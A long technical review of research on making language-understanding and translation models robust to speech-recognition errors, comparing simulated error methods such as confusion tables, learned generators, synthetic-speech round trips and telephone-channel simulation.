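The defence works much better when the noise doesn't remove information. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, tested BERT on typed requests with misspellings, abbreviations, synonyms and other variations. On average, accuracy at identifying the user's intent fell by 13.5 percentage points, and training on similar noise recovered 11.5 points, or about 85% of the loss. Most of the loss came from text in capitals and, in one set of flight requests, from synonyms. Capitals are unfamiliar to the model but remove no information it needs. In the most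 extreme case, they reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 23.3%, and training restored it to 98.8%.

### Small models and scarce data

The gains on DSTC2 were larger for smaller models. A small network without BERT improved from 76.92% to 80.81% on transcripts when trained with three simulated copies, a recovered share of 36%. Part of that gain probably came from having more training examples.

The same problem affects the results for scarce data. With 1% of the training set, augmentation raised the BERT classifier's accuracy on transcripts from 43.67% to 64.94%. Accuracy on reference texts rose by almost as much, from 53.57% to 73.75%. The small network had hardly learnt the task from a quarter of the data, but augmentation raised its accuracy from 12% to 77% on transcripts and from 18% to 88% on reference texts. These gains help a developer with few examples, but most of the benefit has little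 to do with speech recognition.

More copies were only part of the explanation, however. With the full training set and one noisy copy of each sentence, the small network scored 79.66% on transcripts when trained with the confusion table and 77.01% when trained with random replacement. A medium-sized network did slightly better with random replacement, scoring 81.12% compared with 80.81% for the confusion table. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore inconsistent on whether realistic errors are better.

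### Translation

Cui and colleagues' trained generator did better in translation from English. They trained an English-to-German model on 4.5 million sentence pairs and an English-to-Chinese model on 19.4 million, then continued training with one noisy copy of each English sentence. The BLEU scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. CoVoST 2 contains sentences read aloud, and MSLT contains conversations.

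| Translation into | Test set | Correct text, no defence | Transcripts, no defence | Similar-sounding words | Confusion table | Trained generator | Recovered share, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | CoVoST 2 | 50.5 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 12% |
| Chinese | MSLT | 45.3 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 32.0 | 22% |
| Chinese | MSLT, another recogniser | 45.3 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 38.6 | 40% |
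| German | CoVoST 2 | 34.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 11% |
| German | MSLT | 26.2 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 20.2 | 51% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, and the paper's discussion of them swaps the two languages. Similar-sounding replacement recovered nothing on any of the five sets. It lowered the score by 1.5 and 2.5 points on the two Chinese MSLT sets and by between 0 and 0.2 points on the other three. The confusion table recovered between 3% and 15%. Scores on correct text changed by less than one point with the trained generator.

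Extra training alone cannot explain the generator's advantage, since the models trained with the other two kinds of noise had the same extra training. But the amount of noise may explain some of it, because the two simpler simulators changed a fixed 10% of positions, while the generator had learnt how many errors to make.

Unlike word replacement, the generator can also imitate misplaced punctuation. The commercial recogniser turned "having four heart attacks" into "having. For heart attacks." Such errors may be common in conversation, where speakers pause mid-sentence, which could partly explain the large gain on MSLT in German. Cui and colleagues also chose the final version of their generator by how well it predicted MSLT development data, which may have improved its results on that test.

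In one example, a speaker said "Classic margherita pizza" and the recogniser wrote "class. Sick marguerite pizza". Without this training, the translation model produced Chinese that addressed a group of students and described the pizza as unwell. After training with the generator, the model left out both "class" and "sick" and translated the rest. It did not recover "classic", but omitting a word is usually better than adding a false meaning.

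### Similar-sounding errors in Vietnamese

Nguyen and colleagues had more success with similar-sounding replacement. They fine-tuned a Vietnamese–English translation model on about 3,000 sentences, with or without noisy copies, and tested it on transcripts from two recognisers, PhoWhisper and the less accurate wav2vec2. Training on correct text alone gave 33.04 BLEU on reference texts, 26.25 on PhoWhisper's transcripts and 22.40 on wav2vec2's.

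| Text added to the correct sentences | Reference texts | PhoWhisper | Recovered share | wav2vec2 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 33.13 | 27.45 | 18% | 22.77 | 3% |
| Errors written by a language model | 32.59 | 26.68 | 6% | 22.88 | 5% |
| Similar-sounding syllables | 33.72 | 28.29 | 30% | 23.18 | 7% |
| Real transcripts | 33.09 | 27.43 | 17% | 22.96 | 5% |

The similar-sounding method had the highest scores in this comparison. In one example, the recogniser wrote "ích" (useful) for "ít" (little). The model trained on correct text translated it as "usefully", while the model trained with similar-sounding errors correctly wrote "little". Training on the altered sentences without the correct ones gave a score of 28.19 on PhoWhisper's transcripts, so a larger training set doesn't explain the result.

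But the simulator's lead over random replacement is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The score of 28.29 comes from the best of eight reported settings for τ and the number of neighbours. The other seven scored between 27.35 and 27.96 on the same test, compared with 27.45 for random replacement. The simulator also cannot imitate foreign terms written as Vietnamese syllables, such as "phit" for "feet", which made up more than half of PhoWhisper's substitutions.

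The method may have worked here and not for Cui and colleagues for several reasons. Nguyen and colleagues set the error rate from real transcripts and chose replacements by how similar they sounded rather than by word frequency. Vietnamese syllables also make it easy to find a similar-sounding replacement that is a real word. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

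Binici and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to write the errors, brought no significant gain in Vietnamese. In the original English experiment, it improved summaries of 57 acted medical consultations. Mistral-7B's F1 for medical terms was 20.77 without fine-tuning, 16.76 after fine-tuning on correct conversations and 24.17 after adding simulated errors. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 19.90, 20.42 and 22.84. The scores with simulated errors are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from three amounts of simulated data, chosen on the same consultations.

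### Do the errors need to be realistic?

Random word changes can improve accuracy more than errors simulated with a confusion table. Cui and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify what users wanted, and compared several ways of augmenting its training data. One was EDA, a general method that inserts, replaces, deletes and swaps words without imitating a recogniser. On DSTC2, EDA raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%, while the confusion table lowered it to 82.5%. On a set of spoken household commands, EDA raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.8%, and the table raised it to 94.6%. The trained generator did better than both, with 85.2% on DSTC2 and 97.0% on the household commands, but adding real transcripts did better still, with 86.5% and 98.5%.

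The clearest case for training on crude errors comes from Beneš and Burget. They worked on a different task, in which a small language model helps a recogniser choose among its 3,000 most probable transcripts of an utterance. The recordings were dinner-party conversations, and the model's training text had only 522,000 tokens. The table shows the WER of the chosen transcripts (lower is better).

| Training text for the language model | WER |
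|---|---|
| No such model | 48.82% |
| Correct text | 47.69% |
| Random errors at fixed overall rates | 46.92% |
| Errors from a word confusion table | 47.70% |
| Errors from a table counted on the development recordings | 47.97% |

The random errors worked best, and the confusion table brought no improvement. Beneš and Burget found that random errors still worked better when the overall amount of noise was the same, and that removing rare confusions from the table did not help. A table built from confusions counted on the development recordings did no better even on those recordings, so a poor match to the recogniser was not the cause. They suggest that the table's errors were too predictable to teach the model much.

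Beneš and Burget also put random errors into the words that the model had to predict, instead of into its context. This has little to do with recognition errors, yet it reduced the WER to between 47.2% and 47.4%, around half the improvement from random errors in the context. They conclude that the noise mainly acts as regularisation, which prevents a model from memorising its training text. That fits the larger gains that Wang and colleagues found with small training sets. However, the best error rates were about 23% for substitutions and 15% for deletions, close to the recogniser's own 26% and 17%. On an easier task with a WER of around 10%, the method reduced the WER by only about 0.1 points.

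This result may not carry over to most downstream models. Beneš and Burget's model only has to predict which words are likely after a context that contains mistakes. A translation model or classifier often has to infer that "tide" should be "tied", and information about which words a recogniser confuses helps with that.

Realistic errors worked much better than random ones for training models to correct transcripts in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Koch, Zeyer and colleagues, 2025). On the harder of two audiobook tests, the word error rate was 5.33% without correction. A model trained on random replacements reduced it only to 5.06%, while one trained on a recogniser's mistakes on synthetic speech reduced it to 4.15%. Koch and colleagues call the random result preliminary and note that better-designed artificial errors could narrow the difference.

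Random errors still helped when added to realistic ones. In a separate experiment with a better recogniser, Koch and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens in realistic transcripts at random, and the WER after correction fell from 4.00% to 3.79%. Results from repeated training runs differed from their average by no more than 0.06 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Replacement rates of 5%, 10% and 30% helped by similar amounts, which suggests that the exact rate matters less than having some variety.

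Realism also matters when developers use simulated errors to estimate how much recognition errors will reduce accuracy. In a study by Binici and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored an F1 of 19.86 for medical terms when it summarised consultations transcribed by the smallest version of Whisper. It scored about 18 with errors that language models wrote to imitate that recogniser, but only 12.83 with random errors. Testing on random errors would therefore have greatly overestimated the damage the recogniser caused.

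## Simulating errors with synthetic speech and telephone channels

Text-only simulators imitate a recogniser's mistakes. A developer who can run the recogniser can instead collect its actual mistakes by giving it synthetic speech.

### The speech round trip

In a speech round trip, a synthetic voice reads a correct sentence aloud, a recogniser transcribes the audio, and the developer gives the transcript the original sentence's label. *HeySQuAD* (Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues, 2023) did this with questions about Wikipedia passages. One question was about the year in which fire "razed" the Main Building at Notre Dame. An Amazon voice read it aloud, and a small recogniser transcribed "razed" as "raised". The answer is still 1879, so the misheard question and that answer form a new training example.

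The developer needs no recordings or table of confusions. A real recogniser produces the transcript, so homophone errors, misplaced word boundaries and missing punctuation arise as they do in real use. However, the method takes much more computing than replacing words, and it works only for languages and accents that have a synthetic voice. One voice reading a sentence once gives only one version of it, so developers often use several voices, vary the speed or add noise.

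### Telephonetic

An early example is *Telephonetic*, by Larson, Lahlou and colleagues (2019) at the bank Capital One. The method does not simulate telephone lines; its name refers to the party game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes from player to player.

Larson and colleagues used a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence to find particular kinds of word, in their case nouns and adjectives. The program can replace a chosen word with one of the five words closest to it in meaning, according to BERT. It can also convert the word, or the phrase around it, into synthetic speech and back into text. The researchers trained the synthesiser on 24 hours of speech from one reader and adapted it to seven other speakers, with American, Canadian, Indian and Scottish accents. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, transcribed the synthetic speech. Without the rest of the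 sentence as context, it probably made some errors that it would otherwise have avoided.

Larson and colleagues tested a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. They measured its perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about the right word. If the model gives the right words w₁ to w_N the probabilities P(w₁) to P(w_N), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ))

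A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuned on | Correct text | Text with recognition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 37.49 | 92.85 |
| Text with recognition errors | 42.07 | 49.09 |

Training removed 79% of the increase in perplexity, or 70% on a log scale. The log scale is the better measure because a model's training minimises the average of −log P. On that scale, training also raised perplexity on correct text by about 13% of the original increase.

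These figures probably overstate the benefit. The test errors came from the same simulator as the training errors, so the model had already seen the kinds of errors that those voices and DeepSpeech produce. Larson and colleagues also did not test a downstream task. A model can improve at predicting words in garbled text and still be no better at answering questions about it.

### From text to phonemes and back

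Ruiz, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Adapting Machine Translation Models toward Misrecognized Speech*, simulate recognition errors without producing audio. They use only the part of a speech synthesiser that works out pronunciation, which turns a sentence into phonemes. A second program then turns the phonemes back into words, using the recogniser's own vocabulary and language model. The phonemes T UW, for instance, could become "two", "to" or "too". They adjusted this program on a small set of talks so that its output resembled the recogniser's transcripts of those talks.

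The synthesiser's rules also cover numbers and words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. "At 40 paces and" became "at forty paisa Zand". An optional step learns from real transcripts which phonemes the recogniser tends to drop, add or replace, and gives each word five or ten distorted pronunciations. With five pronunciations per word, the same phrase became "at forty paces as and", which looks more like a real mistake.

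Ruiz and colleagues added the altered text to the training data of an English–French translation system and tested it on a real recogniser's transcripts of TED talks, which had a WER of 11.7%. The middle column below shows the number of edits the simulator made per 100 words of the original text, before the researchers added any distorted pronunciations.

| Source of the pronunciations | Edits to the text | BLEU on transcripts |
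|---|---|---|
| No simulated errors | – | 28.44 |
| Recogniser's dictionary | 0.8 | 29.19 |
| Synthesiser | 32.2 | 29.08 |
| Both | 27.2 | 28.91 |

The version that left the text almost unchanged helped as much as the others, and distorting pronunciations made little difference. The best of these settings scored 29.24. The simulated mishearings therefore cannot explain most of the gain. Punctuation is one possible cause, because the researchers used software to restore punctuation and capitals in both the altered training text and the real transcripts, and training may have taught the system to cope with that software's mistakes. In one test sentence, "technologies of mobile communication" contained two added commas. All the systems trained on altered text moved words across them, but the original system did not.

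### Simulating a telephone line

A developer who expects calls can alter the synthetic audio before transcribing it. The usual steps follow the path of a call, starting with the caller's surroundings. If x is the clean audio, h a recording of how a room echoes a short click, and n background noise, the sound at the microphone is

y(t) = Σ h(k) x(t − k) + n(t)

where the sum adds up delayed, weakened copies of the voice. The program then removes high and low frequencies. A traditional line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, and audio with 8,000 samples a second cannot represent anything above 4,000 Hz. This removes part of what distinguishes sounds such as "s" and "f".

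The next step is compression, which can be of two kinds. A codec compresses the data so that the call needs less capacity, and discards some detail. Dynamic-range compression reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds. Finally, the program imitates packet loss, in which pieces of the call never arrive. *Q-BWE* (2026), a paper on restoring the missing frequencies in speech, divides the audio into 20-millisecond pieces, drops 3% or 5% of them at random, and fills each gap with silence or a repeat of the previous piece.

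In *TeleASR-Amharic*, Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026) based their simulation on faults they had found in calls to Ethio Telecom, an Ethiopian operator. Privacy rules prevented them from releasing the calls, so they recorded eight people reading scripted conversations and degraded the audio. Their harshest setting keeps only 400 to 2,500 Hz, adds distortion, heavy noise and a mains hum, and cuts the sound up to three times, for 50 to 200 milliseconds each time. Other settings draw the strength of each fault at random, so that a recogniser cannot adapt to one fixed line.

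The best recogniser in the comparison had a WER of 40.6% on the clean recordings, 49.3% on a simulated modern mobile call and 79.4% in the harshest setting. Fine-tuning it on 1,115 hours of speech, with simulated telephone faults in a tenth of the recordings, reduced the WER in the harshest setting to 60.7%. More of this gain came from the additional speech than from the simulated faults. The WER on ordinary read speech rose from 23.2% to 25.8%. The test calls came from the same simulator as the training faults, so the benefit on real calls is unknown.

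*Where Words Begin and End* (2026) trains a model to find the start and end of each word in a recording. Without training on telephone audio, the model's average error on one test rose from 10.4 milliseconds on clean audio to between 16.5 and 17.8 milliseconds on audio passed through each of six simulated codecs. Training on those codecs reduced that increase to less than one millisecond. The training helped less on real telephone lines. For a mobile codec left out of the training, the error was about 13 milliseconds, and adding that codec to the training hardly changed it. The paper concludes that the remaining error came from information the codec had discarded.

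All of this evidence concerns software that processes audio. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a downstream model on transcripts of simulated calls and then tests whether it handles real ones better. Marilign and colleagues leave the effect on complete spoken-language systems to future work. Showing that the recogniser has improved can't replace such an experiment because, as *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out, scores for audio quality and recognition do not show whether an agent completes its task.

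Researchers use simulated calls to test voice agents. *τ-Voice* (2026) passes a simulated customer's speech through a telephone codec and adds noises such as car horns and sirens. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compares kinds of background noise. Its agents together completed 38.7% of calls with no background noise, 27.4% with café chatter and only 8.6% with a television on. Street noise did not lower the completion rate, which was 41.4%. Some of the agents ran with noise reduction switched off, which may have made the television result worse. Even so, the results suggest that a simulator that adds only traffic or hiss would miss the most harmful kind of noise, other people's speech.

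### Are synthetic voices too clear?

The main objection to the round trip through synthetic speech is that synthetic speech is too clear to cause the errors that human speech does. The synthetic reading of the Notre Dame question caused one wrong word, but when a person read it, Wu and colleagues' recogniser wrote "a might yet was the main building in another name".

Several studies ran human and synthetic readings of the same kind of text through the same recogniser. *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (Soltau, Shafran and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition based on requests to a travel assistant. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas, 2022) uses questions that people had typed into Google. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (Kubis,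 Skórzewski and colleagues, 2023) uses commands to a home assistant.

| Material | Recogniser | WER, synthetic voice | WER, people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests | Google's competition model | 8.2% | 13.0% | Soltau and colleagues |
| Travel requests | Whisper | 4.6% | 8.9% | Soltau and colleagues |
| Home assistant commands | Whisper | 11.2–11.7% | 16.3% | Kubis and colleagues |
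| Questions about a passage | Small audiobook model | 19.6% | 27.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| Search questions | wav2vec 2.0 | 20.7% | 39.6% | Sidiropoulos and colleagues |

Human speech caused more recognition errors than synthetic speech every time. The gap was largest in the last comparison, partly because the synthetic voice had an American accent while the four human readers had French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents.

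The mix of errors also differs. On the travel requests, Google's recogniser left out 3.4% of the words when people spoke but only 0.3% when a synthetic voice did. That accounts for about two thirds of the difference in WER, even though the organisers had already rejected recordings with many missing words. Readers may have skipped some of the words. Either way, the training data for a downstream model trained on transcripts of synthetic speech would contain few missing words, although they are much more common in transcripts of human speech.

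The difference between error rates on synthetic and real speech can grow if the recogniser was trained on synthetic speech. Koch and colleagues found that their recognisers got about 2% of words wrong on synthetic audio and up to 4.8% on real recordings. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on imitations of children's voices had a word error rate of 2.1% on more such imitations and 16.4% on real children.

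Synthetic voices can also be harder to recognise than real speakers, however. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of Turkish recordings and transcribed both. On one collection, the WER for a standard voice from the XTTS synthesiser was 5.7 points lower than for the real speakers, while on another, the WER for a standard voice from Chatterbox was 4.5 points higher. *The State Of TTS* (2025) found that the best commercial voices come close to passing as human, but that does not show that recognisers make errors in the same places as they do with human speech.

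Tuncer and colleagues measured this second kind of likeness by checking whether the sentences that were hard to recognise in the real recordings were also hard in the copies. The correlation was 0.41 with Chatterbox's standard voice and 0.55 when the synthesiser imitated the original speaker from another recording. Two synthetic readings of each sentence in the same imitated voice had a correlation of only 0.69, so part of the mismatch is chance variation in the synthesiser.

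Adding noise to synthetic speech can make the number of errors realistic without putting them in the right places. When one synthetic voice was much too easy to recognise, adding general background noise or echo brought its WER close to that of real speech, but the correlation fell from 0.48 to about 0.40. Tuncer and colleagues recommend imitating the speakers in a small sample of real recordings, and adding the sound of the real microphone and line only if the copies are still too easy to recognise. They studied how to test recognisers, so it remains open whether a downstream model trained on such copies would understand people better.

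Koch and colleagues instead produced more errors by making the recogniser perform worse. They used half-trained versions of it, switched off random parts of its network, hid parts of the audio, or mixed in other recordings. Their strongest combination gave transcripts with a WER of about 60%. However, these errors may not resemble those that a normal recogniser makes with a speaker who is hard to understand.

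### Training on synthetic voices, testing on people

Synthetic errors can be useful for training even if they are milder than real ones. The best test is to train a downstream model on text that has been converted to synthetic speech and transcribed back, then measure its accuracy on transcripts of human speech.

In the DSTC11 competition, the downstream model had to keep a record of what the traveller wanted, such as a destination and a departure time. The score is the percentage of turns where the whole record was correct. Soltau and colleagues trained their models either on written requests or on transcripts of four synthetic voices. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa to find the answer to a transcribed question in a correct passage, and scored it by F1. The table shows results for their model and for the largest DSTC11 model, which had 11 billion parameters.

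| Task and recogniser | Test speech | Correct text, no defence | Transcripts, no defence | Transcripts, round-trip training | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests, Google | Synthetic | 52.8 | 32.1 | 38.4 | 30% |
| Travel requests, Google | Human | 52.8 | 27.9 | 31.8 | 16% |
| Travel requests, Whisper | Synthetic | 52.7 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 33% |
| Travel requests, Whisper | Human | 52.7 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 16% |
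| Passage questions, small model | Synthetic | 93.7 | 80.8 | 92.5 | 90% |
| Passage questions, small model | Human | 93.7 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 71% |

Training on synthetic speech helped with human speech in both studies, but it recovered a smaller share of the loss than it did on synthetic speech. A developer who tests only with synthetic voices will therefore overestimate how well the defence works, by about a factor of two on the travel requests.

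The DSTC11 gains also came with large losses on correct text. With Google's recogniser, the largest model's score on correct text fell from 52.8 to 43.0, a drop of more than twice its gain on human speech. The two smaller models of the same design lost 12 to 13 points on correct text and also did slightly worse on human speech.

In an earlier version of the same test, training on transcripts seemed to help much more. Recognition errors lowered a small model's score from 58.1 to 47.2, and training on transcripts raised it to 56.0, recovering 81% of the loss. But many of the places and times in the test also appeared in the training data, and models had memorised them. When a user asked to go to New York, one model recorded Cambridge. Such a model can give the right answer however badly the recogniser garbles the name. The organisers replaced these details with new ones. The same kind of model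 then scored 41.7 on correct text and 24.1 on transcripts of people speaking in their own words. Training on transcripts raised the second score to 25.6, recovering about 9% of the loss.

Wu and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence against the objection. Training on transcripts of a single synthetic voice gave an F1 of 89.01 on human speech. Training on transcripts of human speech gave 89.14, almost the same, even though those transcripts had far more errors (a WER of 34%, compared with 21%). Part of the gain may have come from training on questions without capitals or question marks, since both sets of transcripts lacked them. Missing capitals can't explain all of the gain, because a version of BERT that ignores capitals still improved from 75.3 to 84.6 with synthetic training.

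A better recogniser removed nearly all the benefit of training on errors. When Wu and colleagues transcribed the human test questions with Whisper, the WER fell to 4.7%. RoBERTa then scored 92.15 without such training, and the best result with it was 92.21.

Sidiropoulos and colleagues also found a benefit on human speech, but assessed it less favourably. Their downstream model searches Wikipedia for passages that answer a question. The score below is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first five passages contained the answer. The test used 700 questions, read by both a synthetic voice and people.

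| Training questions | Synthetic voice | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 38.9% | 16.6% |
| With typing errors | 46.9% | 24.8% |
| With round-trip errors | 55.4% | 30.0% |

Training on synthetic speech raised the model's score by 13.3 points on human speech and 16.5 on synthetic speech. They conclude that this training does not generalise well to people, which seems too harsh, since about four fifths of the improvement carried over. But the model still found the answer for fewer than a third of the questions that people read aloud. Accent explains part of the shortfall. On the full test set, a model trained on a synthetic American voice scored 54.8% with that voice, 53.5% with a synthetic Australian voice and 46.4% with a synthetic Indian one.

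On human speech, the typing errors in the table recovered more than half as many points as the round trip, using a fraction of the resources. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (Druart, Jacqmin and colleagues, 2023) also compared the round trip with a less demanding method, on the DSTC11 travel requests. That method changed random letters in names and other open-ended details, based on which letters a small version of Whisper confused. The round trip used a different recogniser from the one in the test.

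| Training text | Human speech, development set | Human speech, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| With changed letters | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| With round-trip errors | 29.3 | 27.8 |

The round trip did slightly better than the changed letters on one set and clearly worse on the test set. The changed letters' lead on the test set may have little to do with speech recognition, because the model trained on them was better at deciding which kinds of detail a request contained than the model with ordinary training was on correct text. Most of the loss remained with both methods, since correct text gave scores of 50.4 and 47.5.

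### The round trip as a test

Kubis and colleagues used the round trip to test how easily recognition errors mislead downstream models, without collecting any recordings. They converted 2,974 written commands to speech with two synthetic voices and transcribed the speech with Whisper. They then compared each model's output on the original commands with its output on the transcripts. One model identified the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, and another picked out details such as times and names.

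They argue that a fall in accuracy shows only part of the effect, as it did in Tran's test of easily confused words. With one of the voices, the intent model's accuracy fell from about 88% to 84%. The errors turned 134 right answers into wrong ones and 17 wrong answers into right ones, and changed another 37 wrong answers to different wrong answers. The changes that accuracy doesn't reflect matter if a later program acts on the output, because even a different wrong answer can change what that program does.

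The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict which errors would change the output. Frequent errors, such as Whisper writing "Ollie" for "Olly", were often not the most harmful. For each voice, at least 14 of the 20 most harmful errors were not among the 20 most frequent.

Kubis and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of people to check whether synthetic voices are a fair substitute. They took the commands whose transcripts differed from the written text and counted how often the downstream model's output stayed the same. The intent stayed the same in 82% of cases with human recordings, and in 80% and 83% with the two synthetic voices. The details stayed the same in 43% of cases with human recordings, and in 36% and 39% with the synthetic voices. They conclude that synthetic speech can replace recordings in such a test.

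That holds only for how much harm an error does once it occurs. The measure excludes commands that Whisper transcribed perfectly, so it does not reflect how often errors occur. Human speech caused about 40% more errors than synthetic speech. A developer who wants to know how many users will get a wrong response still needs some recordings of people.

Some of the errors came from the synthetic voices rather than from Whisper. An annotator listened to 236 of the synthetic recordings that Whisper had apparently transcribed incorrectly. In about 15% of them, the audio was closer to the transcript than to the written command, so the synthetic voice had mispronounced the text and Whisper had accurately transcribed the mispronunciation.

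## Where training on simulated errors fails

In most tests where training on errors worked well, the same recogniser produced both the training and test errors. That match rarely lasts in practice, because developers switch or update recognisers and new callers have accents that the simulator never covered. Training on errors can also make a model worse at reading correct text, and there is little evidence that it helps today's large language models.

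### A different recogniser

A simulator learns the error patterns of the recogniser it imitates, which is useful until the recogniser changes. Binici and colleagues transcribed their acted medical consultations with several recognisers. The smallest version of Whisper and a version of wav2vec2 had almost the same WER, 44% and 45%, but a different mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. When language models imitated each recogniser, the simulated transcripts were most like those of the recogniser being imitated.

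Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*, trace part of the problem to how researchers collect training data for simulators. Cui and colleagues, for example, discarded every transcript without an error before training their generator. A generator trained this way learns mostly from sentences that one recogniser got wrong, so it alters the words that this recogniser often confuses and leaves other words unchanged. Another recogniser may confuse different words.

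Let x be a correct word and t the word that the simulator writes. Let z be 1 if the word comes out wrong and 0 if it comes out right. An ordinary simulator follows

P(t | x) = Σ P(t | x, z) · P(z | x)

where the sum runs over the two values of z. For a wrong word t, this is the chance that x goes wrong at all, multiplied by the chance that it then turns into t. The term P(z | x) carries the bias, because it reflects which words one particular recogniser gets wrong. Jung and colleagues replace it with a probability that is the same for every word:

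P(t | do(x)) = Σ P(t | x, z) · P(z)

The "do", a notation from causal inference, means that the program sets the word itself instead of taking it from a collection that errors have already filtered.

In an invented example, a recogniser gets "read" wrong 2% of the time and writes "lead" in half of those cases. An ordinary simulator then writes "lead" for "read" 1% of the time, so the downstream model is rarely trained on this error. If the simulator instead gives every word the same 15% chance of being altered, the figure rises to 7.5%. To do this, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each word and alters the word if the number is no higher than the chosen probability, P(z). Jung and colleagues set P(z) to 15% for one group of tests and 21% for another.

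A second program then writes the error. It reads the whole sentence but produces a replacement only for the chosen word. If it writes nothing, the result is a deletion; one token is a substitution, and several tokens amount to an insertion. It had learnt from about 930,000 pairs of correct and misrecognised sentences, all transcribed by DeepSpeech, so its errors could still be peculiar to that recogniser. To reduce this, Jung and colleagues multiply two probabilities:

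P_gen(t | x) = P_n(t | x) · P_ph(t | x)

P_n is what the program learnt from DeepSpeech's errors, and P_ph favours words that sound like the original. During training, the researchers push P_ph towards a similarity score, which is the number of phonemes in a word minus the number of phoneme edits needed to reach the other word, with a minimum of zero. For "cue", which has three phonemes, "queue" scores 3 because it sounds identical, and "sue" scores 1 because it needs two edits. The real measure is finer because it also considers how the mouth forms each sound. The researchers reason that every recogniser confuses words that sound alike, whatever other errors it makes. Nguyen and colleagues found that most substitutions in Vietnamese came from systematic confusions between similar sounds, which supports this.

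### Results with an unfamiliar recogniser

Jung and colleagues tested BERT on three tasks from ASR-GLUE, the set of read sentences that Feng and colleagues recorded at several noise levels. The model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), whether one statement follows from another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They compared their simulator with two versions of Cui and colleagues' generator, one trained on the recogniser used in the tests (matched) and one trained on DeepSpeech, a different recogniser (mismatched). The table shows accuracy in the loudest noise and on correct text.

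| Training text | QNLI, noise | QNLI, correct text | RTE, noise | RTE, correct text | SST-2, noise | SST-2, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 70.22% | 90.00% | 45.84% | 78.57% | 79.11% | 93.51% |
| Mismatched generator | 71.00% | 86.00% | 46.43% | 60.71% | 80.85% | 92.86% |
| Matched generator | 74.00% | 88.67% | 53.57% | 60.71% | 83.98% | 92.86% |
| Jung and colleagues' simulator | 76.89% | 86.00% | 56.55% | 60.71% | 82.36% | 91.56% |

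On QNLI, the mismatched generator recovered 4% of the accuracy lost to noise, the matched one 19% and the new simulator 34%. The new simulator also did better than the matched generator on RTE, but not on film reviews. At the two lower noise levels, the two differed by no more than about one point on every task. Imitating errors that any recogniser might make can work about as well as imitating those of the recogniser in use, which matters to developers who do not know which recogniser they will have.

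The random choice of words is only part of the reason. In a separate test, the downstream model had to pick the right background information for spoken requests to a dialogue system, transcribed by an undisclosed recogniser. Its first pick was right in 57.1% of cases with Cui and colleagues' generator and 66.4% with the new simulator. The new simulator still reached 63.2% without the random choice of words, and 64.5% without the information about pronunciation. It therefore kept about two thirds of its lead over the older generator without the random choice of words, which the paper presents as its main idea.

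The amount of noise may explain some of the rest. Both generators made too many errors. On conversations where DeepSpeech had a WER of 46%, the older generator produced text with a WER of 76% and the new one 66%.

A simulator that gives every word the same chance of error does not reflect how hard rare names are for nearly all recognisers. It corrupts "the" as often as a surname, so many of its errors fall on words that seldom matter. In *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking*, Lee, Im and colleagues (2024) instead aim errors at the words on which the answer depends. GPT-3.5 first rewrites a request with general recognition errors, guided by similar-sounding examples from a real recogniser. It then receives the request again and garbles the words marked as important, such as a destination or a hotel. For example, "I am going to auburn" became "I am flowing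 to auburng".

They tested a small language model, T5-base, on the DSTC11 travel requests. The scores are again the percentage of turns with a completely correct record.

| Text added in training | Names altered | Weaker recogniser | Noisy audio | Better recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 29.9 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Speech round trip | 39% | 29.9 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Random word edits (EDA) | 70% | 29.2 | 28.7 | 33.7 |
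| Translation into another language and back | 73% | 31.7 | 31.3 | 36.3 |
| General errors by GPT-3.5 | 69% | 31.3 | 31.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus errors in important words | 95% | 32.4 | 32.2 | 36.6 |

The gains held with both recognisers, so this approach also works when the recogniser changes. The round trip brought almost no gain, probably because it left most of the names intact. But altering names is not enough, since EDA altered 70% of them and lowered the scores. Translating requests into another language and back does not imitate a recogniser, yet it gave about four fifths of the best method's gain with the better recogniser, so some of the benefit must come from more varied wording.

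Adding errors in important words to the training data also made the model slightly more likely to record details that the traveller had never mentioned. It made 2,000 such mistakes on noisy audio, compared with 1,899 after training on general errors alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model becomes overcautious and detects names where there are none.

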